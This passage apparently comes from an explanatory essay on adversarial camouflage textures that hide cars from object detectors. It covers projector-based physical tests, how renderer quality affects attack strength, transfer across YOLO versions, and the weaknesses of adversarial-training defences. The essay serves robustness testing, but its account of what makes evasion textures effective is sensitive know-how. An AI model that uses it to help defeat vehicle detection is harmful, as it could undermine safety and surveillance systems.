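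The physical test used 3D-printed models and a projector. The researchers projected the original image onto a model and photographed it with a phone. They then repainted the vehicle in that photograph, projected the edited image onto the model, and photographed it again. The first photograph is a useful control. Its colours and brightness differed slightly from the original, but the detector's confidence hardly changed. The projector and camera therefore did not hide the vehicle by themselves, and a visible difference in colour can have almost no effect on a detector.

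The attack counted as successful on all 15 test images, but a detection required a confidence of at least 0.948 for aerial images and 0.806 for the others. The highest scores after the attack were just under 0.55 and 0.71, so some of those vehicles might have counted as detected at a more common threshold of 0.5.

The test also provides little evidence about how well the attack would work in paint. It took place in near darkness, so almost all the light came from the projector, and the projected image already contained its own shading. On a real car in the street, sunlight would add shadows and highlights. Editing the photograph that the phone had just taken also helped the attack, because the network started from the colours that this camera and projector produced.

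### What a failed attack shows about a detector

Safety researchers use adversarial textures to test detectors, and renderer error affects how they should interpret the results. If a printed texture hides a real car in photographs, the detector is vulnerable, however crude the renderer was. A failure could mean either that the detector is robust or that the attack was weak.

Suppose a tester thinks a detector has a 50% chance of being robust, and an attack fails against robust detectors 95% of the time. If the renderer is so poor that the attack also fails against 85% of vulnerable detectors, a failure raises the probability of robustness only to 53%. If a better attack fails against 10% of vulnerable detectors, a failure raises it to 90%.

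The Unreal Engine comparison is an example of this. A tester who tried only FCA would have seen YOLOv3's AP fall from 99.57% to 92.28% and might have concluded that the detector was robust, but ACTIVE lowered AP to 7.29% on the same car in the same town.

Even with a good renderer, an attack can be weak if the texture is optimized against the wrong detector. YOLOv7 looked fairly robust when Suryanto and colleagues tested it with a texture optimized against YOLOv3, with an AP of 41.6%. When they used the same method to optimize a texture against YOLOv7, its AP fell to 21.0%. The new texture also worked better on four other detectors that neither texture was optimized against, where average AP was 19.0%, compared with 34.7% for the first texture.

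Liu and colleagues report the same problem with OPDR, their BRDF-based renderer. Textures optimized against a single detector were strong overall but did poorly against networks with very different designs, such as ConvNeXt. They also cite their earlier finding that a renderer's ability to reproduce real scenes largely limits how strong an attack can be. Lou and colleagues' tests on a model car suggest that this is too simple, since ACTIVE, which uses random brightness changes and a repeated square texture, did better there than several newer attacks.

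In *ALLUDE*'s sample, attacks on traffic lights succeeded in all 8 cases, while attacks on fire hydrants failed in all 10. Detectors may recognize a hydrant mainly by its outline, which paint doesn't change. But some of the hydrants' apparent robustness may also come from the renderer, because the paper notes that Unreal Engine applies textures differently to different objects, so the same texture change can have a weaker effect on the image of one object than on another.

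Renderer error also matters for defences. In the DTA paper, Suryanto and colleagues suggest adversarial training (training a detector on attacked images with the correct labels), but they don't test it. In the fine-tuning experiment with BEVCA, a model trained on CARLA images of an adversarial texture regained nearly all of its accuracy on that texture in simulation.

A detector trained this way learns what the pattern looks like in the renderer. If the renderer leaves out highlights, the detector may recognize the rendered car and still miss a real one in bright sun. A convincing test of the defence would include photographs of printed textures. It would also include new textures optimized against the retrained detector, preferably with a different renderer, so the defence can't pass just by learning the first renderer's mistakes.
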